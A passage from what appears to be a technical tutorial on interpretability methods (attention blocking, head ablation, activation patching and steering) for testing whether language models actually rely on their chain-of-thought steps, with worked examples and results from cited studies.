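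A zero gap in attention weight is even harder to interpret. The model may use every step and find each one wherever it appears. It may also have combined the steps at earlier positions, so that the reading token uses only their result. And because each shuffled sentence follows different text, its value vectors can change while its attention weights stay the same. For example, if a head gives sentence 4 a weight of 0.3 in both versions but the sentence's combined value vector shrinks from length 5 to length 1, the sentence's contribution falls from 1.5 to 0.3.

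## How to block attention or switch off heads

An experimenter can test whether an answer depends on a step by cutting off the model's access to it and running the model again. Attention blocking stops one position in the text from attending to another. Head ablation removes what a chosen head adds to the residual stream, or replaces it with an average. Both methods leave the words of the chain unchanged, so any change in the answer comes from the intervention.

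### How attention blocking works

Language models already block some attention, because no token may attend to later ones. They do this by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which turns those weights into exact zeros. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used the same device to cut other connections. If an experimenter blocks a set of tokens $B$ for the reading token $r$, the weight on any other token $j$ becomes

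$$\tilde{a}_{rj} = \frac{e^{s_{rj}}}{\sum_{m \notin B} e^{s_{rm}}} = \frac{a_{rj}}{1 - \sum_{m \in B} a_{rm}}$$

Blocking a sentence before the softmax raises the remaining weights because they still have to add up to 1. Suppose a head gives 50% of its attention to sentence 4 of the school chain, 10% to sentence 5 and 40% to everything else. Blocking sentence 4 raises the other two shares to 20% and 80%. The answer could then change because the head lost sentence 4 or because its other weights doubled. Setting the weights on sentence 4 to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged but makes the head's output smaller than usual. If both methods have the same effect, the extra weight on other tokens is probably not the cause.

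The experimenter also has to choose which layers to block. Geva and colleagues gave two older models prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", whose correct continuation is "Apple". They blocked the last position's attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in a sliding window of nine layers in GPT-2 (48 layers) and five in GPT-J (28 layers). In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Blocking a window of layers can therefore show at which layers information reaches the last position. To test whether the model needs that information at all, it is safer to block every layer at once, since one layer can supply what another has lost.

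### Blocking one route or all of them

If the experimenter blocks only the reading token's attention to sentence 4 ("The teams need 9 × 2 = 18 balls"), the model can still get the 18 from tokens in between that attended to sentence 4. These include the tokens of sentence 5 and the first words of the answer prefix, "Thus, the answer".

| Blocked attention to sentence 4 | Routes by which the 18 can still reach the answer |
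|---|---|
| From the reading token | The vectors at the prefix and at sentence 5, and the words of sentence 5 |
| From the reading token and the prefix | The vectors and words of sentence 5 |
| From every later token | The words of sentence 5 |

*CASE* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. Even if the answer tokens cannot attend to an instruction in any layer or head, they can still depend on it through the chain's stored vectors and through earlier answer tokens.

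Even the widest block leaves the text of sentence 5 in place, and that sentence repeats the 18 and states the 11. To test whether the model uses sentence 4, the experimenter can end the chain after sentence 4 and block attention to that sentence from both the prefix and the reading token. The model would then have to calculate 18 − 7 itself, with the 7 still visible in the question. If the model usually answers 11 without the block, but its accuracy falls to the no-chain level with the block, it was using something it needed from sentence 4.

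### Matched controls

Any block disturbs the model a little, so the effect of blocking a step means little without comparisons:

- **A region of equal length.** The experimenter blocks the same number of tokens somewhere unimportant, such as the general instructions. This measures the damage from blocking itself. Ideally the region also receives a similar share of attention, because blocking 50% of a head's weight disturbs it more than blocking 2%.
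- **A random step.** Blocking sentence 2 instead of sentence 4 shows whether the model needs this step in particular. A step from a similar position is best.
- **The same step in the shuffled chain.** If blocking sentence 4 does equal harm in both orders, the model uses the sentence wherever it stands, and the attention gap says little about that use.

The experimenter should record the log-probability of the correct answer as well as accuracy.

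### Blocking sentences in long chains

Bogdan and colleagues applied blocking to the 20 long math responses in which they had found receiver heads. They took one sentence at a time and blocked all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

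Here $P(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ without the block and $Q(v)$ is its probability with the block. If the probability of the expected token falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and one other token has all the remaining probability in both cases, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. Bogdan and colleagues averaged the logarithms of these values over each later sentence to get a score for every pair of sentences.

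In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first answered 20, decided to check, and reached the correct answer of 19 by another method. Blocking the sentence in which it decided to check had an unusually strong effect on two later sentences, the one giving 19 as the new answer and the one explaining that leading zeros do not count. These links make sense, but they come from a single problem.

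The researchers compared the blocking scores with their rewriting measure. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 responses and averaged 0.20, rising to 0.34 when only pairs of sentences fewer than five apart were counted. They consider this substantial for such a noisy comparison, but it is too weak to justify relying on a single strong link without further tests. Attention from receiver heads predicted the blocking scores about as weakly, with a correlation of 0.19.

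Bogdan and colleagues' blocking scores, which they describe as direct effects, also include some indirect effects. Blocking a sentence from every later token changes the vectors at all the sentences between it and the one being scored. The method excludes only effects that depend on the model writing different words. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that the model never saw such gaps in attention during training, so some of the changes may be reactions to an unfamiliar state.

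Wei and colleagues, in their work on local attribution, point out two more limits. The KL divergence records any change in the predictions at a sentence's position, even if that sentence remains as likely as before. And blocking one sentence at a time cannot show what the model would do without several of them at once.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used the same kind of blocking on addition problems. The study compared three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct: imitation of example responses, training on preferred responses, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Each unit was a sentence, heading or bullet point. Its score was the largest average divergence it caused in any later unit or in the answer:

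$$\text{importance}(i) = \max\left(\max_{j > i} \text{KL}(i \to j),\ \text{KL}(i \to \text{answer})\right)$$

Units that applied a carry, such as the 1 carried from 7 + 8, scored higher after the second and third stages than after the first. Headings and repetitions of the problem scored low after all three stages. After the third stage, the carry units also scored higher than matched random units, which makes it less likely that blocking arbitrary text would have the same effect.

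A high score does not mean that blocking the unit lowers accuracy. The model from the second stage was about as sensitive to carry statements as the final model, but its accuracy did not improve as much. Taking a maximum also favors early units, because they have more later units in which a large change can occur by chance.

*OBC-Prune* (2026) scores the pieces of text between paragraph breaks and corrects for position differently. It averages each piece's effect over all later tokens, then subtracts the average effect of the pieces before it. A simpler correction would be to draw random comparison units from the same part of the chain.

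### When several positions hold the same information

Blocking one step at a time can miss a step's contribution if other positions hold the same information. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) give an example. They trained a small model, with three layers and two heads per layer, that reasons in six hidden vectors instead of words, with a start marker before the vectors and an end marker after them.

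The model received three numbers. It had to multiply the first two, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50, then do the same with the result and the third number. For 4, 6 and 3, the intermediate result is 4 × 6 + 1 = 25. The second step gives 25 × 3 + 1 = 76, which leaves a final answer of 26 after division by 50.

Liang and Pan used only problems that the model had solved. They blocked the answer position from attending to the six vectors and both markers, in every layer and head. Accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%, close to the 2% expected from guessing among 50 values. The model could not redo the calculation at the answer position, even though the three input numbers were still visible there. Liang and Pan then unblocked one position at a time.

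| The one position made visible again | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Start marker | 4.9% |
| Vector 1 | 87% |
| Vector 2 | 97% |
| Vector 3 | 94% |
| Vector 4 | 80% |
| Vector 5 | 47% |
| Vector 6 | 28% |
| End marker | 4% |

Any one of the first four vectors was enough for at least 80% accuracy. An experimenter who blocked only vector 2 would probably have seen little change, because vectors 1 and 3 could replace it. Blocking each vector in turn might therefore suggest that the model needs none of them, although it fails almost completely when the whole group is blocked.

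Restoring a position shows what the model can use to answer when nothing else is available, which may differ from what it normally uses. With only vector 5 available, the model reached 47% accuracy. But when Liang and Pan replaced that vector's contents with those from another problem and left the other vectors alone, the model switched to the other problem's answer only 0.5% of the time.

Written chains have the same kind of redundancy. For the school chain, the experimenter can block attention to all five sentences, restore them one at a time, and then try pairs. If restoring sentence 5 alone brings back the answer, the model can read its answer from there. But the vectors at sentence 5 also contain information from sentences 1 to 4, so the model may be using more than the words of sentence 5. Blocking attention between the sentences as well would remove this information.

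The same block can help interpret an attention gap. If no sentence can attend to another in either version, shuffling barely changes what each sentence's vectors hold, so any remaining gap comes mainly from position. But this block severely disrupts the model, so the experimenter first has to check that the model still answers correctly on the ordered chain.

### Filler that helps without carrying information

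Baherwani and colleagues used blocking to study why meaningless filler can improve answers. They asked Qwen3-235B to solve 1,000 multiplications of four-digit numbers and inserted about 100 tokens of counting ("1 2 3 4") before the answer. With no worked examples in the prompt, the filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%.

They then blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question. The filler's vectors could no longer contain any calculation specific to the problem, but accuracy was still 60.7%. The log-probability of the correct answer also rose by nearly the same amount, 0.63 without the block and 0.64 with it. The gain is therefore more likely to come from shifts in attention or position than from calculation in the filler.

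Blocking other attention routes did not show that any single route produced the benefit. Preventing the filler tokens from attending to each other lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 48.1%, and blocking attention to the question lowered it from 50.4% to 49.5%. These differences are hard to interpret because accuracy with unblocked filler varied from 47.2% to 50.8% across such comparisons.

Filler can work differently on other tasks. When the same model counted the variables in a piece of code, with animal names as filler, a classifier could recover the correct count from the vectors at the filler up to 70% of the time, compared with at most 57% without filler.

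Even if the answer attends to the chain and accuracy falls without it, the model may not be using the chain's meaning. The multiplication result suggests that counting tokens could meet both conditions. For the shuffled-chain test to establish that meaning matters, the experimenter has to show that the answer depends on what the chain says about the particular problem.

### How to switch off attention heads

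Each head adds a vector to the residual stream. Let $c^h$ be the vector from head $h$, and let $x$ be the residual stream just after the head's layer has added it. An experimenter can remove the vector altogether (zero ablation) or replace it with its average over other problems, $\bar{c}^h$ (mean ablation):

$$x_{\text{zero}} = x - c^h, \qquad x_{\text{mean}} = x - c^h + \bar{c}^h$$

Suppose a head adds about 10 in some direction, with small variations from problem to problem. Later layers may rely on that 10, so removing it can cause errors even if the head's output carries no useful information about the particular problem. Mean ablation keeps the 10 and removes only the variation, which is the part that could carry a step's content.

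As with attention gaps, the experimenter should choose the heads on separate data from the test problems. To look for the heads responsible for the number copying in three small models, Liu ranked heads on one set of GSM8K problems by their attention from the end of the answer prefix to the correct answer in the chain. Liu then zeroed the top five on different problems and compared the result with zeroing five random heads.

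| Model | All heads intact | Top five heads zeroed | Five random heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.0% | 79.0% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Switching off five of Llama's 512 heads, chosen by the attention ranking, lowered its score by 20 points. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 random sets of five heads would be expected to lower it as much (p < 0.001), so the ranking did find heads that matter in this model.

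Removing Qwen's top five heads didn't reduce its accuracy, which could mean that those heads are unimportant or that other heads can replace them. Removing more heads supports the second explanation. Accuracy was 93.5% without the top ten heads, 85.5% without 14, 67.5% without 15 and 22.0% without 20. Liu concludes that Qwen spreads the copying over many heads. But the random comparison for Qwen removed only a single set of five heads, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would fall if 20 random heads were removed.

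In Gemma, the effect of removing a head depended heavily on the type of ablation. Zeroing head 4 in layer 14 lowered the score by 19.4 points, but replacing its output with the average lowered it by only 0.5. The head's useful contribution was therefore mostly the same on every problem. This head was not among the five that attended most to the answer, so selecting heads by attention alone would have missed it.

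Mean ablation also weakens the result for Llama, which lost at most 6.5 points. When the outputs of 20 heads were replaced with their averages, Qwen lost 33.5 points, less than half its loss under zeroing, and Gemma lost 52. Heads that look unimportant alone can evidently matter as a group.

Liu's method switches off a head at every position, so it also affects how the model processes the question and the chain. Switching off the head only at the token where the model reads from the chain would isolate the head's role in that reading.

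Bogdan and colleagues ablated heads while their 14-billion-parameter model wrote whole solutions, so the experiment tests the writing stage and the readout together. They used 32 math problems with 16 attempts at each, and compared receiver heads with the same number of other heads from the same layers. Matching the layers was necessary because most receiver heads are in late layers, where ablating any head might do more or less damage than in earlier layers.

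| Heads ablated (of 1,920) | Receiver heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads made no significant difference, whether they were receiver heads or others. The two kinds differed clearly only at 512 heads (p = 0.02), more than a quarter of the model's heads. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, but most of the loss came from removing so many heads of any kind.

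### Combining interventions with the shuffle

An attention gap identifies heads that respond to the order of the steps. To test whether this response affects the answer, the experimenter can use a keep-end shuffle to find the heads with the largest gaps on one set of problems, then switch those heads off on another set. For comparison, the experimenter also switches off random heads from the same layers. Both groups need testing on ordered and shuffled chains.

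Let $E$ be the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer after an ablation. The effect specific to the chosen heads and to the ordered chain is

$$I = \left(E_{\text{gap}}^{\text{real}} - E_{\text{random}}^{\text{real}}\right) - \left(E_{\text{gap}}^{\text{shuffled}} - E_{\text{random}}^{\text{shuffled}}\right)$$

Suppose that ablating ten heads with large gaps lowers the model's score by 0.90 on the ordered chain and 0.30 on the shuffled one, while ablating ten random heads lowers it by 0.25 on each. Then $I$ = 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60, so the chosen heads contribute to the answer mainly when the steps are in order. If ablating them lowers the score by 0.90 on both chains, $I$ is zero, and their sensitivity to order does not explain why they contribute to the answer.

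If switching off the chosen heads hurts performance on the ordered chain no more than switching off random heads does, the gap does not reflect use of the reasoning steps. Qwen's results are a reason to repeat the comparison with larger groups of heads before drawing this conclusion, since other heads may compensate for the loss of a few.

Comparing against random heads is especially important when the chain is shuffled. Liu looked for heads in Qwen that were sensitive to the order of the steps, but ablating the candidates had no clearly greater effect than ablating random heads from the same layers (p = 0.38). Liu's explanation is that almost any ablation harms the model when its chain is shuffled. Without the comparison, that harm could look like evidence of a specialized mechanism.

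A more selective version leaves the heads on and blocks only their attention to the chain. This preserves any facts the heads bring in from the question, which full ablation would remove.

Basu and Chakraborty's largest gap, 19 points for the R1 model on sentiment classification, would be a good first target. They take it as a sign that the model deeply processes its chain even on this task. But they also describe Qwen3-8B as reading its reasoning when that reasoning is decorative, so by their own account a gap does not establish that the answer depends on the chain. An experimenter could stop the answer prefix and the reading token from attending to the chain while leaving the review visible. If the R1 model still gives the same label with nearly the same probability, it does not need the chain for its answer.

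## How to replace a step's internal representation

Activation patching replaces information in the model, whereas blocking a step or switching off a head only removes it. The experimenter runs the model on two chains that differ in one step, copies the vectors at that step from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes to the one the copied step implies. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends using such methods to check a chain against the model's internals before relying on it as an explanation.

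### How a patch works

Suppose the experimenter cuts the school chain off after sentence 4 ("The teams need 9 × 2 = 18 balls"), so that the answer does not appear in it. A patch then takes three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the question, the four sentences and the answer prefix, and answers 18 − 7 = 11.
2. **Source run.** The model reads the altered chain from earlier, in which a false first step leads to 50 pupils, 10 teams and 20 balls. The experimenter saves the residual stream at the tokens of the 20 in one layer.
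3. **Patched run.** The model reads the clean text again. At the chosen layer, the experimenter overwrites the vectors at the 18 with the saved ones, and the remaining layers run as usual.

If $h^l_p$ is the clean vector at position $p$ after layer $l$, and $\tilde{h}^l_p$ is the saved one, the patch is

$$h^l_p \leftarrow \tilde{h}^l_p \quad \text{for every token } p \text{ of the patched number}$$

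The text in the third run still contains 18. If the model now answers 13, it took the 20 from the vectors at that position. Both numbers should be the same length in tokens, or some of the copied vectors will end up at the wrong positions.

### Why a predicted answer is stronger evidence

Overwriting vectors can damage a run regardless of what they contain, so a fall in accuracy shows that something at that position mattered, but not that the model needed the 18. A better test is to predict the answer the copied value would lead to and count how often it appears. Suppose a patch changes the answer in 30 of 100 chains. If the patch only causes damage, and the wrong answers spread evenly over 20 plausible numbers, the predicted answer should appear once or twice. If it appears 28 times, the model is almost certainly using the copied value.

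Earlier studies mostly measured how much disrupting the chain damaged the answer. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) found that answers were often independent of the chain's content, even when the chain was long and laid out a strategy. This kind of test can give reason to doubt that a model uses its chain, but when it finds an effect, it can't identify which content influenced the answer.

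### Lookup problems with a known target

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, built problems in which every patch has a predicted answer. Each prompt lists facts about made-up names and asks the model to follow a series of two to six relations, writing down the name it reaches at each step. Because the names are made up, the model cannot recall the answers from training. The following item is invented, but has the same format:

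- The mentor of Dax is Wug.
- The rival of Wug is Blick.
- The neighbor of Blick is Fep.
- The neighbor of Toma is Zup.

The question is "Who is the neighbor of the rival of Dax's mentor?" The model writes Wug, Blick and Fep as its three steps and answers Fep. For the source run, the experimenter changes the second fact so that Wug's rival is Toma, and the model writes Wug, Toma and Zup.

The experimenter then returns to the original prompt, replaces the vectors at "Blick" in step 2 with those from "Toma", and lets the model continue. The facts and the written step still contain Blick, but if the model works from the patched vectors, it will look up Toma's neighbor and answer Zup. The original prompt includes the fourth fact to make this lookup possible. An answer of Fep means the patch had no effect, and any other name means it only disrupted the model.

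Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane wrote 50 problems of each length and one altered version for every step, 1,000 in all. They patched only the chains that had the right format and answer, which left 224 of 250 problems for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers.

| Intervention | Answer moves to the predicted name |
|---|---|
| Edit the step's text | 88.2% |
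| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch the step in layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patch the step in layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch the same vectors into a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |

The second row is a positive control. The model has to use the fact, so a perfect method should change the answer almost every time. This method changes it 83% of the time, which measures how much it can detect. Patching the step in layer 8 achieves 76.9 / 83 = 93% of that rate (the paper gives 96%). In the random-position control, the answer changes only 11.3% of the time, so the location of the vectors matters. That is still far more than chance would produce, and introducing the name anywhere in the text may sometimes be enough to change the answer.

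In another control, the researchers patched in a name that came from a different problem and did not appear in the current facts. The model gave that name as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases, so it rarely just repeated the patched-in name.

The overall success rate still includes some simple copying. In the last step of each problem, the name the model writes is also the answer, so a patch there can succeed if the model merely repeats the patched name. The last step is the altered one in 250 of the 1,000 altered versions. Separate rates for last and earlier steps would show how often the model carried a patched name through a further lookup.

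### Whether editing the text overstates the effect

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited a step's text by replacing the name in the chain, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. On the same steps, editing changed the answer 11.4 percentage points more often than patching layer 8 did. In 111 cases only the edit changed the answer, and in 14 only the patch did. They conclude that text editing overstates how much answers depend on the steps, because the model may just be rereading a chain that no longer makes sense.

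The gap could also mean that patching understates this dependence. A patch in layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it, whereas editing the text changes the name in every layer. The patch also misses about 17% of cases where the model certainly needs the patched fact, so part of the gap probably comes from the method. A model that follows an edited step is using what the step says, which is enough to support the content claim.

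The gap was largest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points for two steps compared with 6.6 points for six. Qwen3-4B's rate under patching stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. Qwen3-1.7B's rate averaged 54.8%, falling from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones. The smaller model seems to depend less on its written steps as problems get longer, but it solved fewer than half of the problems, so the six-step figure may be based on few chains.

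### Patching between differently shuffled chains

Patching can also help locate where word order or step order affects a model. Wang and Wei ran a model on a chain with all its words shuffled and on the same chain with three-word blocks shuffled. They copied the vectors at every chain position from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. The correct answer's lead over its competitors differed between the two runs, and they measured how much of that difference each patch recovered.

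Patches in layers 4 to 12 recovered most of it, and patches in later layers much less. Layer 4 was the first layer tested, so the useful range may start earlier. Replacing every vector in an early layer is close to replacing the whole text, so high recovery there is unsurprising. The decline is more informative because it suggests that by the later layers the model has already moved the information it needs out of the chain.

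Wang and Wei also patched the first, second and third words of each block separately. Patching the second or third word recovered more than patching the first. This fits their view that a word's vector becomes more useful once it includes information from neighboring words, as when "present" follows "45 are". The experiment tested word order in one pair of models on MMLU-Pro, so it doesn't show whether the order of steps matters.

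Liu tested step order by copying the outputs of individual attention heads from runs on ordered chains into runs on shuffled ones. Liu ranked the heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 34 problems, then copied the outputs of the top 20 together on another 150. This raised accuracy on shuffled chains from 69.3% to 88.0%, recovering 61% of the accuracy lost to shuffling. Copying the output of a single first-layer head raised it to 81.3%.

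Six of these 20 heads were also among the 20 that attended most to the answer. Two random sets of 20 from the model's 336 heads would share about one, so attention helps identify these heads but misses most of them. Liu describes the analysis as exploratory and did not report patching 20 random heads for comparison.

The recovery also does not show that these heads follow the order of the reasoning, because a head's output from the ordered chain may contain the answer. A keep-end shuffle with the answer hidden in both versions would remove this shortcut.

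A more direct test of step order would copy each sentence's vectors from the ordered run to the same sentence's position in the shuffled run. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, the rotation happens inside each attention layer, so the copied vectors would take on the new position but keep information from the text that originally preceded the sentence. If this restores the accuracy lost to shuffling, the loss came mainly from sentences following the wrong text. Otherwise, the sentences' changed positions are a more likely cause.

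As with blocking, the experimenter can compare the two orders. If replacing the 18 with a 20 changes the answer to 13 equally often in both, the model uses the number regardless of the order.

### Patching in distilled R1 models

Zhang and colleagues patched activations in the three distilled R1 models whose attention they had measured. They used pairs of simple questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. Filtering left 59 pairs for the Llama model, 67 for the larger Qwen model and 22 for the smaller Qwen model. They gave both reasoning chains in a pair the same closing phrase and padded them to equal length, then copied the vectors at the end of the reasoning from one chain into the other.

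They measured the result with the difference $LD$ between the model's scores for the two possible answers:

$$\text{normalized difference} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{target}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{target}}}$$

The source run supplies the vectors, and the target run receives them. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the patched run fully matches the source. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, patching the answer in the reasoning raised the value to about 0.5. If the score for 5 is 4 points higher than the score for 6 on the pentagon chain and 4 points lower on the hexagon chain, a value of 0.5 makes the two scores equal, so the model would favor neither answer. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the patch as highly effective in flipping the answer.

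The patched token was the final answer stated in the reasoning, so the experiment tests how the model carries a finished answer from its reasoning into its response. It does not test intermediate steps. The rest of the reasoning was still about the original shape, which may be why the model moved only halfway.

Patches to the answer in the reasoning lost their effect in the middle layers, while patches to the tokens just before the final answer started to work there. The middle layers therefore seem to move the answer from the reasoning to those later tokens, and they are roughly where the researchers had found their reasoning-focus heads. The effect was stronger when the reasoning and the response introduced the answer with the same formatting tag. A shared tag would help heads that match repeated tokens and copy whatever followed them.

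### Patching individual features

A residual-stream vector holds many kinds of information, so replacing all of it may change more than the experimenter intends. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild such vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each vector. Researchers call these directions features and hope each one stands for a single concept.

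Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026), used sparse autoencoders to patch two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on GSM8K problems. They ran each problem with three worked examples in the prompt and again with none. They copied selected features from the first run into the second and measured the log-probability of the correct answer. In the larger model, it rose consistently, and in one setting it rose by more than 3.2 after they copied only two features. In the smaller model, the patches did not reliably raise it and often lowered it.

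This experiment is less relevant to written steps than its title suggests. The patch applies to layer 2 at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it tests the effect of the worked examples. The experiment also includes no prediction of which wrong answer the patch should produce.

Randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the two runs. The researchers take this as a sign that the useful information is spread over many features. But they trained a separate dictionary for each kind of prompt, so feature 17 in one need not correspond to feature 17 in the other. If they matched features by number, the ranking by difference would be largely arbitrary, which could also explain why the top-ranked features did no better than random ones.

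*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removed features instead of copying them. Nearly all of the effect on the model's answers came from removing features that were active both with and without a chain. Removing the features that were active only with a chain added nothing to the effect. A chain may therefore act through the same internal process that the model uses to answer without one, although this test does not trace how a particular step affects the answer.

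### Early layers and the identity of the word

A patch in a very early layer amounts to changing the word, because the vector there represents little besides that word. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge this and therefore base their main result on layer 8. The rate hardly changed between layers 4 and 8, and the effect disappeared only by layer 20. But the vector at layer 8 must still identify the name, so a patch there still partly amounts to changing the word.

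This objection is more serious for the computation claim than for the content claim, because changing a word is a fair way to test whether the answer depends on that word. To show that the model also uses what it has worked out, an experimenter can patch text that is identical in both runs. For example, the sentence "Everyone present joins a team" could follow a step about 45 pupils in one chain and 50 pupils in the other. If copying the sentence's vectors from the 50-pupil run into the 45-pupil run moves the answer toward the one for 50 pupils, the effect cannot come from swapping a word.

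### When the model reacts to the intervention

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found that an intervention can change how much a model relies on a step. They gave GPT-OSS-20B three-digit addition problems with reasoning chains in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the chain includes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model would write 641 next.

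| What the experiment changed | Next result follows the change |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

If an experimenter had changed only one copy of the number, the model would have seemed to make little use of it. When both copies agreed, the model followed them every time. It probably compares sources and gives less weight to one that conflicts with the rest.

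The effect also depended on which layers were patched. Patching the second 511 in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered result, while patching it in earlier or later layers mostly left the original result. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect the conflict and that a patch after those layers comes too late for the model to adjust.

To test this, the researchers recorded attention patterns on 20 other addition problems and imposed them while the model read the altered chains. The model followed the change in 21.1% of cases with attention left free, 73.3% with patterns from unaltered chains, and 14.7% with patterns from altered chains. Fixing attention therefore does not by itself produce the increase, and the model normally seems to shift its attention away from a number that does not fit.

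The result is less clear for some other steps. When the model only had to repeat the final sum, imposing either kind of attention pattern made it follow the change less often. Kang and colleagues think the borrowed patterns damage the model's normal processing in this case.

These findings matter for the shuffled-chain test because the model can also react to the shuffle itself. Its attention may move because the text looks wrong, even if it would use the steps the same way in either order. The findings also complicate the comparison between editing and patching, because text edits had more effect than patches in the lookup problems but less effect than middle-layer patches in the additions. The additions give the model a second copy of the number and an easy way to check it. In the lookups, each name normally appears once in the chain, and the model needs it immediately for the next step.

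An experimenter can change every copy of a value, test a range of layers and report the results for all of them. If the model continues writing after an intervention, it may restore the original value. When Kang and colleagues let a model continue, it openly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 chains they labeled by hand. Models can also restore a deleted step later in the chain, so *Thought Branches* (2025) repeatedly samples new text until similar content stops reappearing. The experimenter should therefore record whether the original value returns before the answer.

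### Unfamiliar states and artificial tasks

Patching can create a combination of vectors that never occurs in normal use. Liu argues that the method avoids this problem because both runs supply real activations, but activations from two different runs may never occur together. In the lookup example, patching puts the vectors for Toma alongside vectors that the model computed from text containing Blick.

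According to the research that Kang and colleagues review, a patch can activate a route that the model does not normally use, which makes an unimportant representation look important. Other parts of the network can also compensate for the patch, which hides the importance of the representation it replaced.

A predicted answer only partly solves the first problem, since the patch could still produce that answer by an unusual route. A useful control is to copy vectors for the same number from a differently worded chain. If replacing an 18 with another 18 changes the answer, the patch itself is causing damage. In Qwen3-4B, at most 19% of the patches to steps led to an answer that was neither the original nor the predicted one.

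The lookup problems are also unlike most reasoning. Each step is a single name in a fixed format, and the model can barely skip any of them. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane note that mathematics and code may give different results, and that they tested only two small models from one family. Natural chains contain repetition, plans and checks, and changing one of their steps often doesn't imply a particular wrong answer. Arithmetic is a reasonable task to test next because changing a number still gives a clear prediction.

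### Steering a model toward or away from a step

An experimenter can also leave a step's content alone and try to change whether the model uses it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, first scored how much each step mattered. They made small changes to the numbers in a step and measured the effect on the probability of the model's original answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers changed too:

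$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}|\right)$$

TTS stands for True-Thinking Score, and each $\Delta$ is the change in probability. The second term can detect a step that the model would use if the other steps were unreliable. Most steps scored close to zero.

The researchers then averaged the residual stream at the last token of high-scoring steps, did the same for low-scoring steps, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that they could add to every token of a step, or subtract from it. They tried this on steps with deliberate errors:

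- **Engagement.** The model answers correctly despite the faulty step. Adding the direction should make it use the step and go wrong.
- **Disengagement.** The faulty step misleads the model. Subtracting the direction should make it disregard the step and answer correctly.

For comparison, they used random vectors of the same length and also changed the attention to the step directly, multiplying it by 100 or setting it to zero in one layer. The table gives the share of answers that flipped on the MATH problems, with the best layer for each method. The direction came from a different set of problems.

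| Test and model | Attention changed | Random vector | Direction from TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, R1 model (7B) | 10.0% | 2.0% | 49.8% |
| Engagement, Llama-3.1 | 7.5% | 5.0% | 14.0% |
| Engagement, Nemotron | 21.7% | 21.5% | 59.5% |
| Disengagement, R1 model (7B) | 23.9% | 30.2% | 69.2% |
| Disengagement, Llama-3.1 | 35.4% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Disengagement, Nemotron | 42.7% | 44.6% | 56.3% |

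The engagement results are more convincing because, in two of the three models, random vectors rarely had the same effect. But Zhao and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success. Checking for the specific wrong answer that the faulty step implies would show whether the model had used the step or just become confused.

In the disengagement test, random vectors alone corrected 30% to 48% of the answers on MATH and up to 77% on AIME problems. Almost any disturbance to a faulty step can keep it from causing a wrong answer, so only the improvement over random vectors supports a specific mechanism. For Llama-3.1 on MATH, that improvement was about 6 percentage points.

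Adding the steering direction also raised attention to the step by 193% on average, and subtracting it lowered attention by 32.3%. But multiplying the attention weights by 100 in one layer made the R1 model follow a faulty step in only 10% of cases. More attention may accompany greater use of a step, but increasing attention in a single layer was usually not enough to make the model use it.

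## How many examples are needed and how to set a threshold

An attention gap measured on 50 examples would change with another 50 examples or with new shuffles of the same chains. The importance of a 7-point gap depends on how large these changes are, so the analysis should start from the gap in each example.

### One gap per example

Let $A_i$ be the attention measure on the real chain of example $i$, and $A_{ik}$ the same measure on its $k$-th shuffle. With $n$ examples and $K$ shuffles of each chain,

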